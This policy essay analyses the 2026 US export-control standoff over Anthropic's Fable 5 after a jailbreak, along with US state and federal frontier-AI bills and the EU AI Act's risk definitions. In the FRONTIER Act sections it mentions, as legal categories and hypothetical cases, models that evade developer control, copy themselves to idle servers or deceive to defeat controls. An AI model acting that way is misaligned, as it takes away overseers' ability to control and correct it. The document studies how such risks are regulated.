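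Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on two models anyway. Anthropic had added safeguards against cyber misuse to Fable 5, a public version of its more restricted Mythos 5, and released it on 9 June. On 12 June Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the company needed a licence to give any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to either model, even inside the United States. The company had no way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Sources told Axios that it had been given 90 minutes to comply (*Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle*).

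The legal basis was an "is informed" letter, which the department's export-control bureau uses to privately tell a single company that it needs a licence. According to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Lutnick cited a regulation on military-intelligence users in listed countries, including China and Russia. He also cited a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used that power before, as Dawn reported in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

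The Harvard essay doubts that using Fable counts as exporting it. The regulations treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil as an export. But someone who types a question into Fable sees only the answer, never the weights (the numbers that make up the model). The bureau has long regarded cloud computing as a service outside these rules. Commerce could reply that a foreign laboratory can copy much of a model's ability by training its own model on the answers. The essay responds that the rule on releases to foreigners exempts compiled software, even though engineers can laboriously work back from it to the original code.

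Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, is more sympathetic to the government. He thinks some of a model's answers might be controlled technology if they contained information needed to build a cyber weapon. But that would justify banning every answer to every foreigner only if Anthropic's filters did not work, and the two sides disagreed about whether they did. He also notes that the House passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote use, which suggests its members thought existing law did not cover it.

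In his letter, Lutnick said the government was acting because of the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere would use the models. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter contained no details, and said it understood the concern to be a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. According to the company, the technique had exposed a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, thought the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon operable. He accused Anthropic of putting its consumer model "over safety", which brought "safety" back into the argument as a word for national security.

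On 30 June, Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters that Amazon researchers had found the jailbreak and that in one case Fable had produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. This helps explain the government's worry, but not why the restriction was based on nationality. An American criminal could have used the same jailbreak, and he could have kept his account if Anthropic had been able to sort its users by nationality. A safety recall would have covered everyone. Rozenshtein observes that the order could also have barred some of the Anthropic researchers best placed to fix the problem.

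In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick what standard he had applied, whether other models had the same abilities, and who would decide when to restore access. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts urged the administration to lift the restrictions. Adam Gleave, who runs the AI safety research firm FAR.AI, told Axios that "things feel very ad hoc". The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objected on different grounds, arguing that export controls work only where officials can track physical goods.

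The administration's motives for the export controls were harder to judge because it had already quarrelled with Anthropic. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had responded by declaring it a "supply-chain risk". Officials had treated a company's ethical limit on the use of its product as a danger to national security. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the export controls when they followed. Since the government had published no criteria, outsiders could not tell how far officials were acting on the jailbreak or the quarrel.

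Lutnick eased the controls on 26 June by letting "certain trusted partners" use Mythos. Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, found it unclear what Anthropic had done to satisfy him. Four days later, after the company added a safeguard that blocked the reported technique, he lifted the remaining controls but reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement. According to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Lutnick wrote that officials had been working to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. Researchers normally use the term to mean that a system pursues the goals its designers intend.

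S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export-control bureau, confirmed to a House committee in July that other departments had conducted no review, and said none was required. He said that assessing frontier models was CAISI's job and that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the June order's voluntary route. CAISI, which Lutnick had presented a year earlier as a relief from national-security restrictions, was now part of a system for imposing them, again without a new law.

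Anthropic itself thinks the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Rozenshtein likewise wants Congress to set standards. The episode supports them, but it also shows the limits of a statute. Congress had already passed the 2018 Act, and its phrase "essential to national security" was loose enough for Lutnick to apply it to a chatbot that anyone could use just days earlier.

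### Four aims in Senator Warner's bill

A bill from Senator Mark Warner of Virginia, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), would write some of this into law. It begins by separating safety from security, much as Lin and colleagues do. It defines a safety incident as an event that materially increases the risk of a system endangering human life, health, property or the environment. A security incident is one that makes it easier to manipulate a system or to extract information about it without permission. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI, would keep a public database of both kinds of incident and have to distinguish between them.

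The bill then joins the two in its definition of a frontier model. A model qualifies if it performs at a high level, or could be modified to do so, on tasks that pose a serious risk to "national security, national economic security, or public health or safety". Of these four aims, the bill leaves "national economic security" undefined for this purpose, and it could mean protecting trade secrets, keeping banks running or staying ahead of China. Discrimination fits none of the four unless someone can show that it damages health or safety.

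Because the aims are joined by "or", officials could bring a model under the law without ranking them. They would still have to decide how much risk is "serious" for each, which requires comparing harms as different as a loss of competitive advantage and the chance of an epidemic. The bill gives this work to a new AI Risk Board at NIST, which would develop the process for deciding which capabilities count. The board would decide by majority vote and could meet in closed session to discuss classified or commercially sensitive information.

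The aims would also conflict once officials had tested a model. Suppose the model finds a serious flaw in software that hospitals use. To protect the public, officials would tell the hospitals at once. An intelligence agency might prefer to keep the flaw secret and exploit it against foreign governments, and economic officials might want banks to have the repair first. The government already has a procedure for deciding whether to disclose such flaws, and the bill raises the question of whether that procedure can cope with the number that AI now finds. The bill does not rank the aims, although Tucker would want legislators to do so.

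The loose definition would matter more if the bill let the board forbid a release, but it does not. A developer would have to register a frontier model and give the NSA access to it, including its weights, at least 21 days before release. A developer that failed to give access would have seven days after a warning to withdraw the model and hand it over, or face fines of at least $100,000 a day. A company could meet all these requirements and still release a model that the NSA considered dangerous.

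The choice of officials may decide how the four aims are ranked in practice. NIST, the commerce secretary, the Treasury secretary, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency would each appoint at least one board member, and the commerce secretary would add outside experts, some of them from AI companies. The health department would appoint nobody, although public health is one of the four aims. An intelligence agency would receive the models before release.

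## How American frontier AI bills define catastrophic risk

Senator Warner's bill would leave officials to decide which risks are "serious". The drafters of another group of American bills have tried to settle that question in advance by defining a "catastrophic risk" as a risk of harm above a set number of casualties or amount of damage, arising in one of a few listed ways. California and New York have enacted definitions of this kind, and in July 2026 members of Congress put a version into the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill on the most powerful AI models. The wording changed a good deal along the way, and many of the changes affected which groups of possible victims the law would cover.

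### From SB 1047 to the FRONTIER Act

The series began in 2024 with SB 1047, a bill by California state senator Scott Wiener. According to *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the bill would have required developers to write safety protocols before training a large model, keep the ability to shut it down, and withhold it if it posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. He agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but objected that the bill was not "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities".

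Newsom then convened a group of experts, and Wiener drew on their report for his next bill, SB 53. It requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to report the worst incidents to the state, but it does not forbid anyone to release a model. In July 2025 the bill covered risks to more than 100 people, a threshold that had dropped to 50 by September, according to the committee's second analysis.

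New York's legislature had meanwhile passed the RAISE Act, which set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* sets out how the two bills then differed. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act with amendments in December 2025, and Gluck's updated comparison describes its definition of catastrophic risk as identical to California's.

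In June 2026, U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, with provisions ranging from teacher training to data centre cooling. After seven weeks of comments, according to Capitol Releases, they reworked the part on frontier models and introduced it separately as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925.

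| Version | Deaths or serious injuries | Damage | Other limits on the harm | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California, 2024) | Mass casualties | Huge financial losses | Release barred if the risk was unreasonable | Vetoed, September 2024 |
| SB 53, July 2025 version | More than 100 | More than $1 billion | A single incident, scheme or course of conduct | Replaced by later amendments |
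| SB 53, final version | More than 50 | More than $1 billion, not counting lost equity value | A single incident | Signed, 29 September 2025 |
| RAISE Act (New York), as passed in June 2025 | 100 or more | At least $1 billion | Weapons or crimes only, with a strict test of causation | Amended on signature |
| RAISE Act, as amended | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Signed, 19 December 2025 |
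| Great American AI Act (Congress, June 2026) | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | No single-incident limit | Discussion draft |
| FRONTIER Act (Congress, July 2026) | More than 50 | More than $1 billion, not counting lost equity value | A single incident | Introduced 23 July 2026; sponsor has since revised it |

The *Section-by-Section Summary, FRONTIER Act* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists Illinois's SB 315 with the California and New York laws as closely related statutes on frontier safety.

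The FRONTIER Act has not become law, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. In August one of its sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, was pressing for the committee to take it up in September (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). By early December Trahan had produced a revised bill without Obernolte's formal support, though she said the two were still talking. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counts it as one of three serious frontier bills before Congress, alongside Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a draft SAFE AI Act from three House members. This section examines the clause from the version that Obernolte and Trahan introduced together in July.

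### Where the numbers came from

The listed ways of causing harm can be traced to the experts' report, which Wiener quoted in his statement to the California committee. The report had pointed to growing evidence of danger from "AI-enabled hacking or biological attacks, and loss of control". The committee knew that it was choosing among harms. Its July analysis describes bias, deepfakes, privacy violations and lost jobs as harms that have already occurred, and calls widespread harm from malicious actors or from loss of control "less-established". SB 53's safety provisions nevertheless deal with the less-established harms. The committee argued that if legislators waited for stronger evidence, it might be too late to act.

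The exclusions came out of bargaining. The committee's September analysis lists thirteen ways Wiener had narrowed the bill to meet objections, while several business groups opposed it or wanted it amended. He excluded lost share value and information already available elsewhere. He also raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, dropped a requirement for independent audits, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

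None of this explains the figure of 50. Lowering the floor from 100 to 50 widened the law, but the committee's list omits that change and includes only changes that narrowed the law. Supporters may have won the lower figure in return for their concessions, but that is a guess. Obernolte and Trahan kept the figure of 50. Their section-by-section summary of the FRONTIER Act states it without giving a reason, and the summary of their June draft does not mention it. In *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026), the six House members supporting the draft explained why they wanted a national law, but not why the threshold for a catastrophe should be more than 50 people.

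I don't think this is a serious defect. A legislature that sets a speed limit of 70 can't prove that 69 would have been wrong, but the limit is still useful because everyone can read it. Unlike America's inflation target, this floor was chosen by elected legislators. Still, Tucker wants the public to debate such choices, and these documents contain no explanation of why the floor is not 20 or 500.

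### The clause taken apart

Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a risk is catastrophic if it is "foreseeable and material" and if a company's work on a frontier model would "materially contribute" to harm above one of two floors. Either more than 50 people must die or suffer serious injury, or the damage to property must exceed $1 billion. The harm must also arise from "a single incident" in which the model does one of the following:

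- It gives someone help that is not publicly available in developing or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon.
- It acts without meaningful human oversight and carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The words **"foreseeable and material"** concern probability, and the bill's list of definitions includes neither. Because a risk must be foreseeable, companies do not have to assess dangers that nobody could have imagined, and the people those dangers would hurt are not covered. Which risks count as foreseeable depends heavily on whose foresight counts, since a company's own safety staff, who have seen its private test results, may foresee things that an outside expert would not.

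"Material" sets a minimum probability without giving a figure. Suppose one company's staff see a one-in-ten chance that their model will help someone kill 60 people, and another's see a one-in-a-thousand chance that theirs will help someone kill 10,000. Someone who compares expected deaths will think the second model worse, at ten deaths rather than six, while someone who looks only at probability may dismiss its risk as immaterial. The clause allows either reading. Much of the dispute over how likely an AI catastrophe is could therefore recur as a dispute over what "material" means.

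In choosing the phrase **"materially contribute"**, drafters decided how far a developer should answer for harm that somebody else commits with its model. The New York legislature first chose a much stricter test. According to Gluck's first comparison, harm inflicted by another person would have counted only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in it, that person's conduct was a foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities, and someone could reasonably have prevented it. The strict test suited the original New York bill, which forbade companies to deploy a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. New York's final act used California's looser phrase instead. Congress's drafters wrote only "as a result of a frontier model" in June, then adopted California's phrase in July.

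The looser phrase protects more people because a model need not be the main cause of an attack. It still leaves out people hurt in attacks to which a model contributed only slightly. The FRONTIER Act also excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute, but this seems redundant because the main test already rules out such harm.

The clause applies only to frontier models, which the sponsors' summary describes as those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The definition excludes injuries caused with the help of a smaller model, however serious.

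The bill's threshold is death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Deaths and serious injuries count equally, so an attack that seriously injured 51 people would meet the threshold, but one that killed 50 would not. The sponsors' summary and Gluck's tables give the figure as "50+", which would include exactly 50, but the bill requires more than 50. The bill does not define "serious injury", so it is unclear whether lasting psychological damage would count. The two kinds of harm cannot be added together, so an incident that killed 40 people and destroyed $900 million of property would not qualify.

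The two floors also imply a value of about $20 million per casualty, if $1 billion of damage is as grave as 50 casualties. Any law that triggers the same duties at either a number of casualties or a dollar amount of damage implies such a value, though there is no sign that anyone intended this one.

The damage floor favours expensive property. An attack that destroyed 10,000 homes worth $80,000 each would cause $800 million in damage and would not qualify, while one that destroyed 1,001 homes worth $1 million each would. This part of the clause therefore protects poor districts less than rich ones, unless the attack also injures enough people.

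The definition does not distinguish among risks above its minimum thresholds. A plot that might injure 51 people and human extinction both count as catastrophic risks. The drafters left differences in size to the bill's separate test of whether a company has reduced a risk enough.

The phrase **"a single incident"** excludes harm that builds up. California's July 2025 version was broader, since it also covered a "scheme, or course of conduct", which could have included thousands of small thefts by one system. The congressional draft of June 2026 had no such limit, but the sponsors added it in July. The limit leaves out people whom AI harms one at a time, such as fraud victims and users whose mental health a chatbot damages. Officials can investigate an event more easily than a trend, but a thousand separate deaths are no less bad than a thousand in one incident, and legislators who adopt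 this limit are choosing to act only on the latter.

Even with sudden attacks, it is sometimes unclear what counts as a single incident. If someone released a pathogen and people kept falling ill for a year, most readers would probably call that one incident. It is harder to say the same of malicious software that a model keeps revising while the software attacks one hospital after another.

The test in the weapons clause has changed from whether the model gave "expert-level" help, in California's law, to whether the help was publicly available, in the FRONTIER Act. A model that coached a beginner through a published method might be giving expert-level help with public information. Lawyers could argue about whether the coaching itself was "publicly available", especially if a rival company's chatbot offered the same coaching.

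The bills have differed on whether catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks that people carry out with a model's help. In July 2025 the California bill covered models that could "conduct or assist in a cyberattack". The final law covers only cyberattacks that a model carries out with no meaningful human oversight, so that clause excludes an attack that a criminal directs with a model's help. The federal draft of June 2026 had the same gap. In July the sponsors added cyber weapons to the list of weapons, which closes at least part of it. The government had spent much of June restricting Anthropic's models over fears of this kind of misuse, but the sponsors do not link the change to those restrictions in their summary.

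The short list of crimes includes murder, assault and theft, but not manslaughter, sabotage or unlawful discrimination. California's earlier version covered any "serious or violent felony", as well as extortion and theft. New York's original bill covered crimes in general.

This leaves out most accidents, which is odd for a law about safety. A frontier model running a chemical plant might misread a sensor and vent a gas that kills 200 people. Nobody would have built a weapon, the model would not have escaped anyone's control, and a person who made the same honest mistake would not be guilty of murder or assault. The risk of such a disaster is therefore probably not a catastrophic risk under the FRONTIER Act, although preventing it is what safety engineers have traditionally meant by safety. In Lin and colleagues' terms, the clause is more about security, plus the special case of a model that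 its makers cannot control. A defender of the clause could fairly reply that chemical plants already have their own safety laws.

A company need not count the risk from information that people can find in a substantially similar form elsewhere. This exclusion does not cover information available elsewhere only from another AI model of the same general kind, so companies cannot claim it by citing one another's products. The exclusion reflects a judgment that a company should answer only for the danger its model adds. It also leaves out harm caused by someone who would never have found the information without the model.

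The definition also exempts lawful activity by the federal government, the most powerful user of these models. If the armed forces used a frontier model in a lawful strike that killed 60 civilians, the risk of those deaths would not count as catastrophic. Congress may think military law is the right place to judge such uses. State police forces and foreign governments are not exempt.

Finally, the bill excludes "the loss of value of equity" from its definition of property. Without this exclusion, a company might have to treat a fall in a competitor's share price as damage. The exclusion also leaves out investors' losses on shares, including those of people who depend on a pension fund. It mentions only equity, so a loss in the value of bonds might still count.

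### Five invented cases

The following examples show how these parts work together. In each, the model is large enough to count as a frontier model.

Suppose first that investigators link a popular chatbot to 60 suicides over a year. The deaths exceed the floor, but they did not occur in a single incident. They would not count even without that limit, because they fit none of the pathways. The chatbot gave no help with a weapon and did not evade control, and encouraging a suicide is not ordinarily murder or assault. The June draft, which had no single-incident limit, would have excluded these deaths for the same reason. The sponsors did give young users some attention, since their summary says that states could keep their own laws protecting minors. But a federal official concerned only with catastrophic risk would have no reason to look at the chatbot.

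The definition is easiest to apply to a model that could help someone make a biological weapon capable of injuring 60 people. The clause concerns risk, so nobody has to be hurt. If the injuries would be serious and the help is not publicly available, the only remaining question is whether the risk is foreseeable and material. The lowered casualty threshold also matters most in this case. Sixty injuries would have been too few under the California bill of July 2025 and New York's original bill, but they are enough under both states' final laws if the help is expert-level.

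A hiring model that rejected applicants because of their race would not meet the definition, however many it rejected. If it rejected 100,000, it would have 2,000 times as many victims as the casualty floor requires, but none would have died or suffered the kind of injury the drafters seem to have had in mind. Their lost wages might exceed $1 billion, but courts would be unlikely to treat a job someone never had as property. Even if they did, discrimination is not on the list of crimes. Supporters of a broad mandate will regard this as the clause's largest omission, while supporters of a narrow one will think the clause is working properly.

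A model that escapes its developer's control and harms nobody is harder to classify. Escape is one of the pathways, but a risk counts as catastrophic only if it could lead to harm above one of the floors. The developer might say that the model copied itself to an idle server and did nothing there, so the risk was never material. A critic might answer that a model that escaped once could do much worse next time.

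The bill makes that argument unnecessary for incident reporting. Developers must report a separate category of event, the "critical safety incident", to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security. Loss of control of a frontier model counts as one whether or not it hurts anyone. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, notes that three of the four kinds of incident require no harm, and suggests that a model which breaks out of its testing environment would qualify. The other two kinds that require no harm are unauthorised access to a model's weights and deception by a model to defeat its developer's controls, though deception counts only if it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

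California's law is much weaker on this point. A developer there has to report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. The July 2025 version had also covered financial damage, but Wiener narrowed the condition to satisfy opponents. The state might therefore hear nothing about a harmless escape, the sort of warning a regulator concerned with catastrophe would most want. The federal bill, however, does not define "loss of control", and developers could disagree about whether a model that briefly ignored an instruction had escaped. After an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Subramanyam wanted to add language on containing models.

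If AI trading systems set off a panic that wiped $5 billion off share prices, the equity exclusion would remove the entire loss, even though it is five times the damage floor. If a model instead broke into brokerage accounts and stole $5 billion in cash, the loss would count, because theft is on the list and the owners would have lost the property itself. A bank regulator might find this distinction strange, since a market collapse can ruin more people than a robbery. But financial regulators already supervise trading, and without the exclusion an AI safety office might have to consider every sharp fall in the stock market.

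### What is fixed and what still needs judgment

A closed definition would have prevented much of what happened to the British and American institutes. Peter Kyle dropped bias from his institute's work in a speech. Under the FRONTIER Act, no official could add bias to the list of catastrophic risks or remove biological weapons from it without a new law. The under secretary could raise the amount of computing power, revenue or spending at which the bill's duties apply, but could not change the definition's thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion or its three pathways. Similarly, California's technology department recommends changes to the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, and the legislature decides whether to adopt them.

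The under secretary's power over computing thresholds could still affect who is protected. As engineers learn to build dangerous models with less computing power, a threshold set too high would exempt some of those models. The bill requires the under secretary to choose thresholds that cover the models and developers presenting catastrophic risk, but permits only increases. If smaller models became dangerous, Congress would have to change the law to cover them.

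With a closed list, legislators have to foresee the important harms themselves, and they can be slow to correct a mistake. Assisted hacking disappeared from the California bill in September 2025 and reappeared ten months later in a federal bill that has not passed. An agency with a duty simply to promote "AI safety" could have taken up assisted hacking immediately, or dropped it just as quickly.

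The words "foreseeable" and "material" still need interpreting, and companies would be the first to interpret them. Each large developer would have to identify the thresholds it uses to judge whether a model has a capability that could pose a catastrophic risk. Federal officials would set minimum requirements for the frameworks containing these thresholds, and auditors would check them. Two honest companies could test equally capable models and disagree about whether the danger was material. If no attack followed, the casualty figures would not show which company was right.

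## How European Union law defines systemic and unacceptable risk

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), or AI Act, covers far more than the few kinds of disaster that American drafters counted as catastrophic risk. It bans some uses of AI, usually described as posing "unacceptable risk", and sets detailed requirements for others, such as hiring software. It also places extra duties concerning "systemic risk" on companies that make the most capable general-purpose models. Politicians negotiated the bans line by line, but they defined systemic risk so broadly that a group of outside experts later decided much of what it would mean in practice.

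### Several purposes and a broad definition

The purposes of the AI Act, listed in Article 1 (reprinted in the law firm Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER I*), are to improve the EU's internal market, promote "human-centric and trustworthy" AI and support innovation, while ensuring a high level of protection for health, safety and the rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Article 1 mentions democracy, the rule of law and environmental protection alongside those rights.

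Safety is therefore only one of the things the Act protects. Because the Charter forbids discrimination, the Act can treat it as a breach of rights without settling whether it is also a safety problem. But Article 1 does not rank the Act's purposes. The word "while" might suggest that companies may pursue commercial aims only as far as health and rights allow. However, "supporting innovation" follows the same "while", so the grammar doesn't settle which purpose comes first.

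The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. An official must therefore consider both, but the definition does not specify how to combine them. Like the American word "material", it leaves open whether a likely small harm is worse than an unlikely large one.

Article 3(65) defines systemic risk through three conditions:

1. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced ones.
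2. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
3. The impact must be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the company that makes a model to the businesses that build products on it and their customers.

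The AI Act's definition of systemic risk sets no minimum number of casualties or amount of damage, and it does not limit the harm to a single incident. The phrase "society as a whole" could cover almost anything. The definition also covers more models than the American bills do, because the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training uses more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

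### How politicians chose what to ban

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act lists banned practices instead of setting a general test for unacceptable risk. Each institution that worked on the law wanted a different list.

In April 2021, the European Commission initially proposed banning four uses of AI. The first three were harmful subliminal manipulation, the exploitation of people made vulnerable by age or disability, and "social scoring" by public authorities, which means rating people's trustworthiness by their behaviour or personal traits. The fourth was police use of real-time remote biometric identification in public places, typically with software that checks people's faces against a watch list as they walk past a camera.

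The Commission attached three exceptions to the ban on police use of the technology. Officers could use it to search for particular victims of crime, including missing children, and to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to someone's life. They could also use it to find suspects in any of 32 kinds of offence, provided the maximum sentence was at least three years.

National governments, which negotiate EU laws in the Council, wanted to give the police more freedom. The position they agreed in December 2022 dropped the requirement that a threat be imminent and added threats to critical infrastructure. But it also extended the ban on social scoring to private companies.

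The European Parliament took a much stricter view. In June 2023 its members voted to remove every exception and ban real-time identification in public places for everyone, including private companies. They added bans on predictive policing, on building face databases by scraping the internet, and on police, border guards, employers or schools using software that claims to read people's emotions.

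In December 2023, negotiators for Parliament and the Council reached a deal that kept the exceptions for police in a narrower form. Police may look for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, and may act against an imminent threat to life or a genuine threat of terrorism. They may also look for suspects in 16 kinds of offence, if the maximum sentence is at least four years. A court or an independent authority must authorise each use, in advance unless the case is urgent. Each country decides whether to allow any of these uses.

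Parliament gave up its complete ban in exchange for a shorter list of crimes. It also won several of its new prohibitions, but in weaker forms. The ban on emotion recognition, for instance, applies to workplaces and schools but not to police stations or borders. Employers may still use the technology for medical or safety reasons, so legislators put safety ahead of workers' privacy.

The law allows face recognition in the search for someone facing four years in prison but not for someone facing three. No measurement of risk could explain that line, which is a compromise between politicians who weighed privacy against catching criminals differently. Tucker would want politicians to make that kind of choice, but he would probably object that they made the final bargain in private.

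The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amends the AI Act to ban AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. The bans apply from 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). The law's preamble justifies them by citing the spread of "nudification" apps and the lasting harm to victims, especially women and children. It acknowledges that the bans restrict freedom of expression and the freedom to run a business, but defends those restrictions as proportionate.

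Even these bans leave the enforcer to decide how much a system's safeguards must reduce the likelihood of such material. A company may not sell a system intended to produce the material. It also may not sell a general image generator that lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards if users can foreseeably and repeatedly make it produce the material. Under the preamble, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood.

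Parliament approved the package by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's press release *AI Act*. The package also postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which companies had found burdensome. Michael McNamara, one of Parliament's lead negotiators, called the ban on nudification apps "a key part of the Parliament's mandate" in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*. Members may have accepted the delay partly in exchange for the ban, although his remark doesn't prove it.

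### How the Code of Practice narrowed systemic risk

The Act requires makers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, but legislators did not write a similar list for these risks. Instead, the Act provides for a voluntary Code of Practice that explains how to assess and reduce them. The Commission appointed independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, to chair the drafting. Close to 1,000 participants from AI companies, universities and civil society groups took part, according to *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* (Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris, 2025). Two of its three authors were among them, and Caroli had helped to write the Act as a parliamentary staffer.

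DLA Piper's *EU AI Office publishes a first draft* gives the six risks on the experts' main list in the first draft: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, automated AI research, manipulation and large-scale discrimination. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) treated automated research as part of losing human oversight and narrowed discrimination to cases that were illegal, large-scale and not the result of intentional misuse of a model. It put privacy violations, child sexual abuse material and intimate images on a separate list of risks that companies had to consider.

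The third draft, published in March 2025, moved discrimination off the main list and made the separate list optional. Only four risks remained compulsory: hacking, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

The chairs defended the change partly by citing the Act, which requires a systemic risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities. Much simpler software can reject job applicants by race. In a later statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs called the Act's requirement the "core component" of the definition. They had drafted the rules assuming that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow them.

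The chairs also thought that other laws dealt better with the optional risks. *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), a reply from the European office of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, disputes both arguments. It contends that the chairs confused the question of which models are powerful enough to regulate with that of which risks their makers should assess. It argues that once a model qualifies, its maker should have to consider everything the definition mentions, including fundamental rights.

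CDT cites two other parts of the Act to support this reading. The preamble gives harmful bias, discrimination and loss of privacy as examples of systemic risk. The Act also requires companies to report serious incidents, which include breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights. Under the third draft, a company might have had to report a kind of harm it did not have to look for beforehand.

CDT points out that most of the AI Act's protections for fundamental rights apply to finished AI systems, not to the models inside them. A firm that builds a hiring tool must reduce the risks it can control through the tool's design, but it may be unable to remove a bias from a model it has licensed from someone else. The Digital Services Act requires assessments of risks to rights, but only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Digital Markets Act,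 which curbs the power of the largest technology companies, contains no duties on fundamental rights.

CDT also cites research finding that larger models understood African American English better but were more prejudiced against its speakers. If that holds generally, some discrimination worsens as models become more capable. It still might not be "specific" to the most capable models, since smaller ones discriminate too.

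The chairs seem to have the better argument about the word "specific", because CDT's reading makes the word almost redundant. But the chairs' reading makes it hard to see why legislators used discrimination as an example of systemic risk. They could have settled the matter by adding a sentence to the text.

In late March, the Act's lead negotiators wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, to complain that the draft presented mandatory duties as "entirely voluntary" (Fortune, 2025). They said companies had to test for risks including large-scale discrimination and disinformation. A letter from campaigners, *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), objected to the downgrading of risks involving fundamental rights, child sexual abuse material and intimate images.

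American AI companies had meanwhile increased their lobbying against parts of the Act, according to Fortune, and European lawmakers worried that the Commission wanted to please the Trump administration. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues report that a participant in a drafting workshop spoke of reducing demands on companies so that Europe would not miss out on AI innovations. Agence Europe's *Reporters Without Borders pulls out of European 'AI Code of Practice' negotiations* reports that the organisation left the talks on 2 April, complaining of the industry's "overwhelming influence". Lobbying may have helped shorten the list, but the chairs' argument about the word "specific" does not depend on it.

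The final version, published in July as the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), keeps the four compulsory risks and drops the optional list. Companies must instead search for further risks under the five headings in the Act's definition. The Code gives many examples, including discrimination, privacy, public mental health, the environment, economic security, animal welfare and the concentration of power.

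A company must therefore consider discrimination but may then decide that the risk is not systemic. It can readily argue this because the Code also lists specificity to high-impact capabilities as an essential characteristic of a systemic risk. Bruna Martins dos Santos of the human rights group WITNESS thought the final text "more balanced" than the drafts but still too favourable to the private sector, according to WITNESS's *The EU GPAI Code of Practice*.

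The Code cannot change the Act. In a note to the European Commission's second draft, the AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models for the Commission, pointed out that systemic risk must mean the same thing for every company, whether or not it signs the Code. The office thought the list might eventually belong in its own guidelines. Companies can rely on the Code to show that they comply with the Act, but the preamble to the European Union's 2026 amendments describes such codes as having "limited legal effect". A court could still hold that the Act requires companies to assess large-scale discrimination.

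Legislators judged intimate images and child sexual abuse material much more harshly than the experts did. The March 2025 draft of the Code treated both as optional risks, but sixteen months later Parliament and the Council banned systems that generate them. Although the experts were listing the risks of the most advanced models and the ban applies to AI products of any size, the Code's list was still a poor guide to which harms European politicians thought most serious.

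### The five cases under European rules

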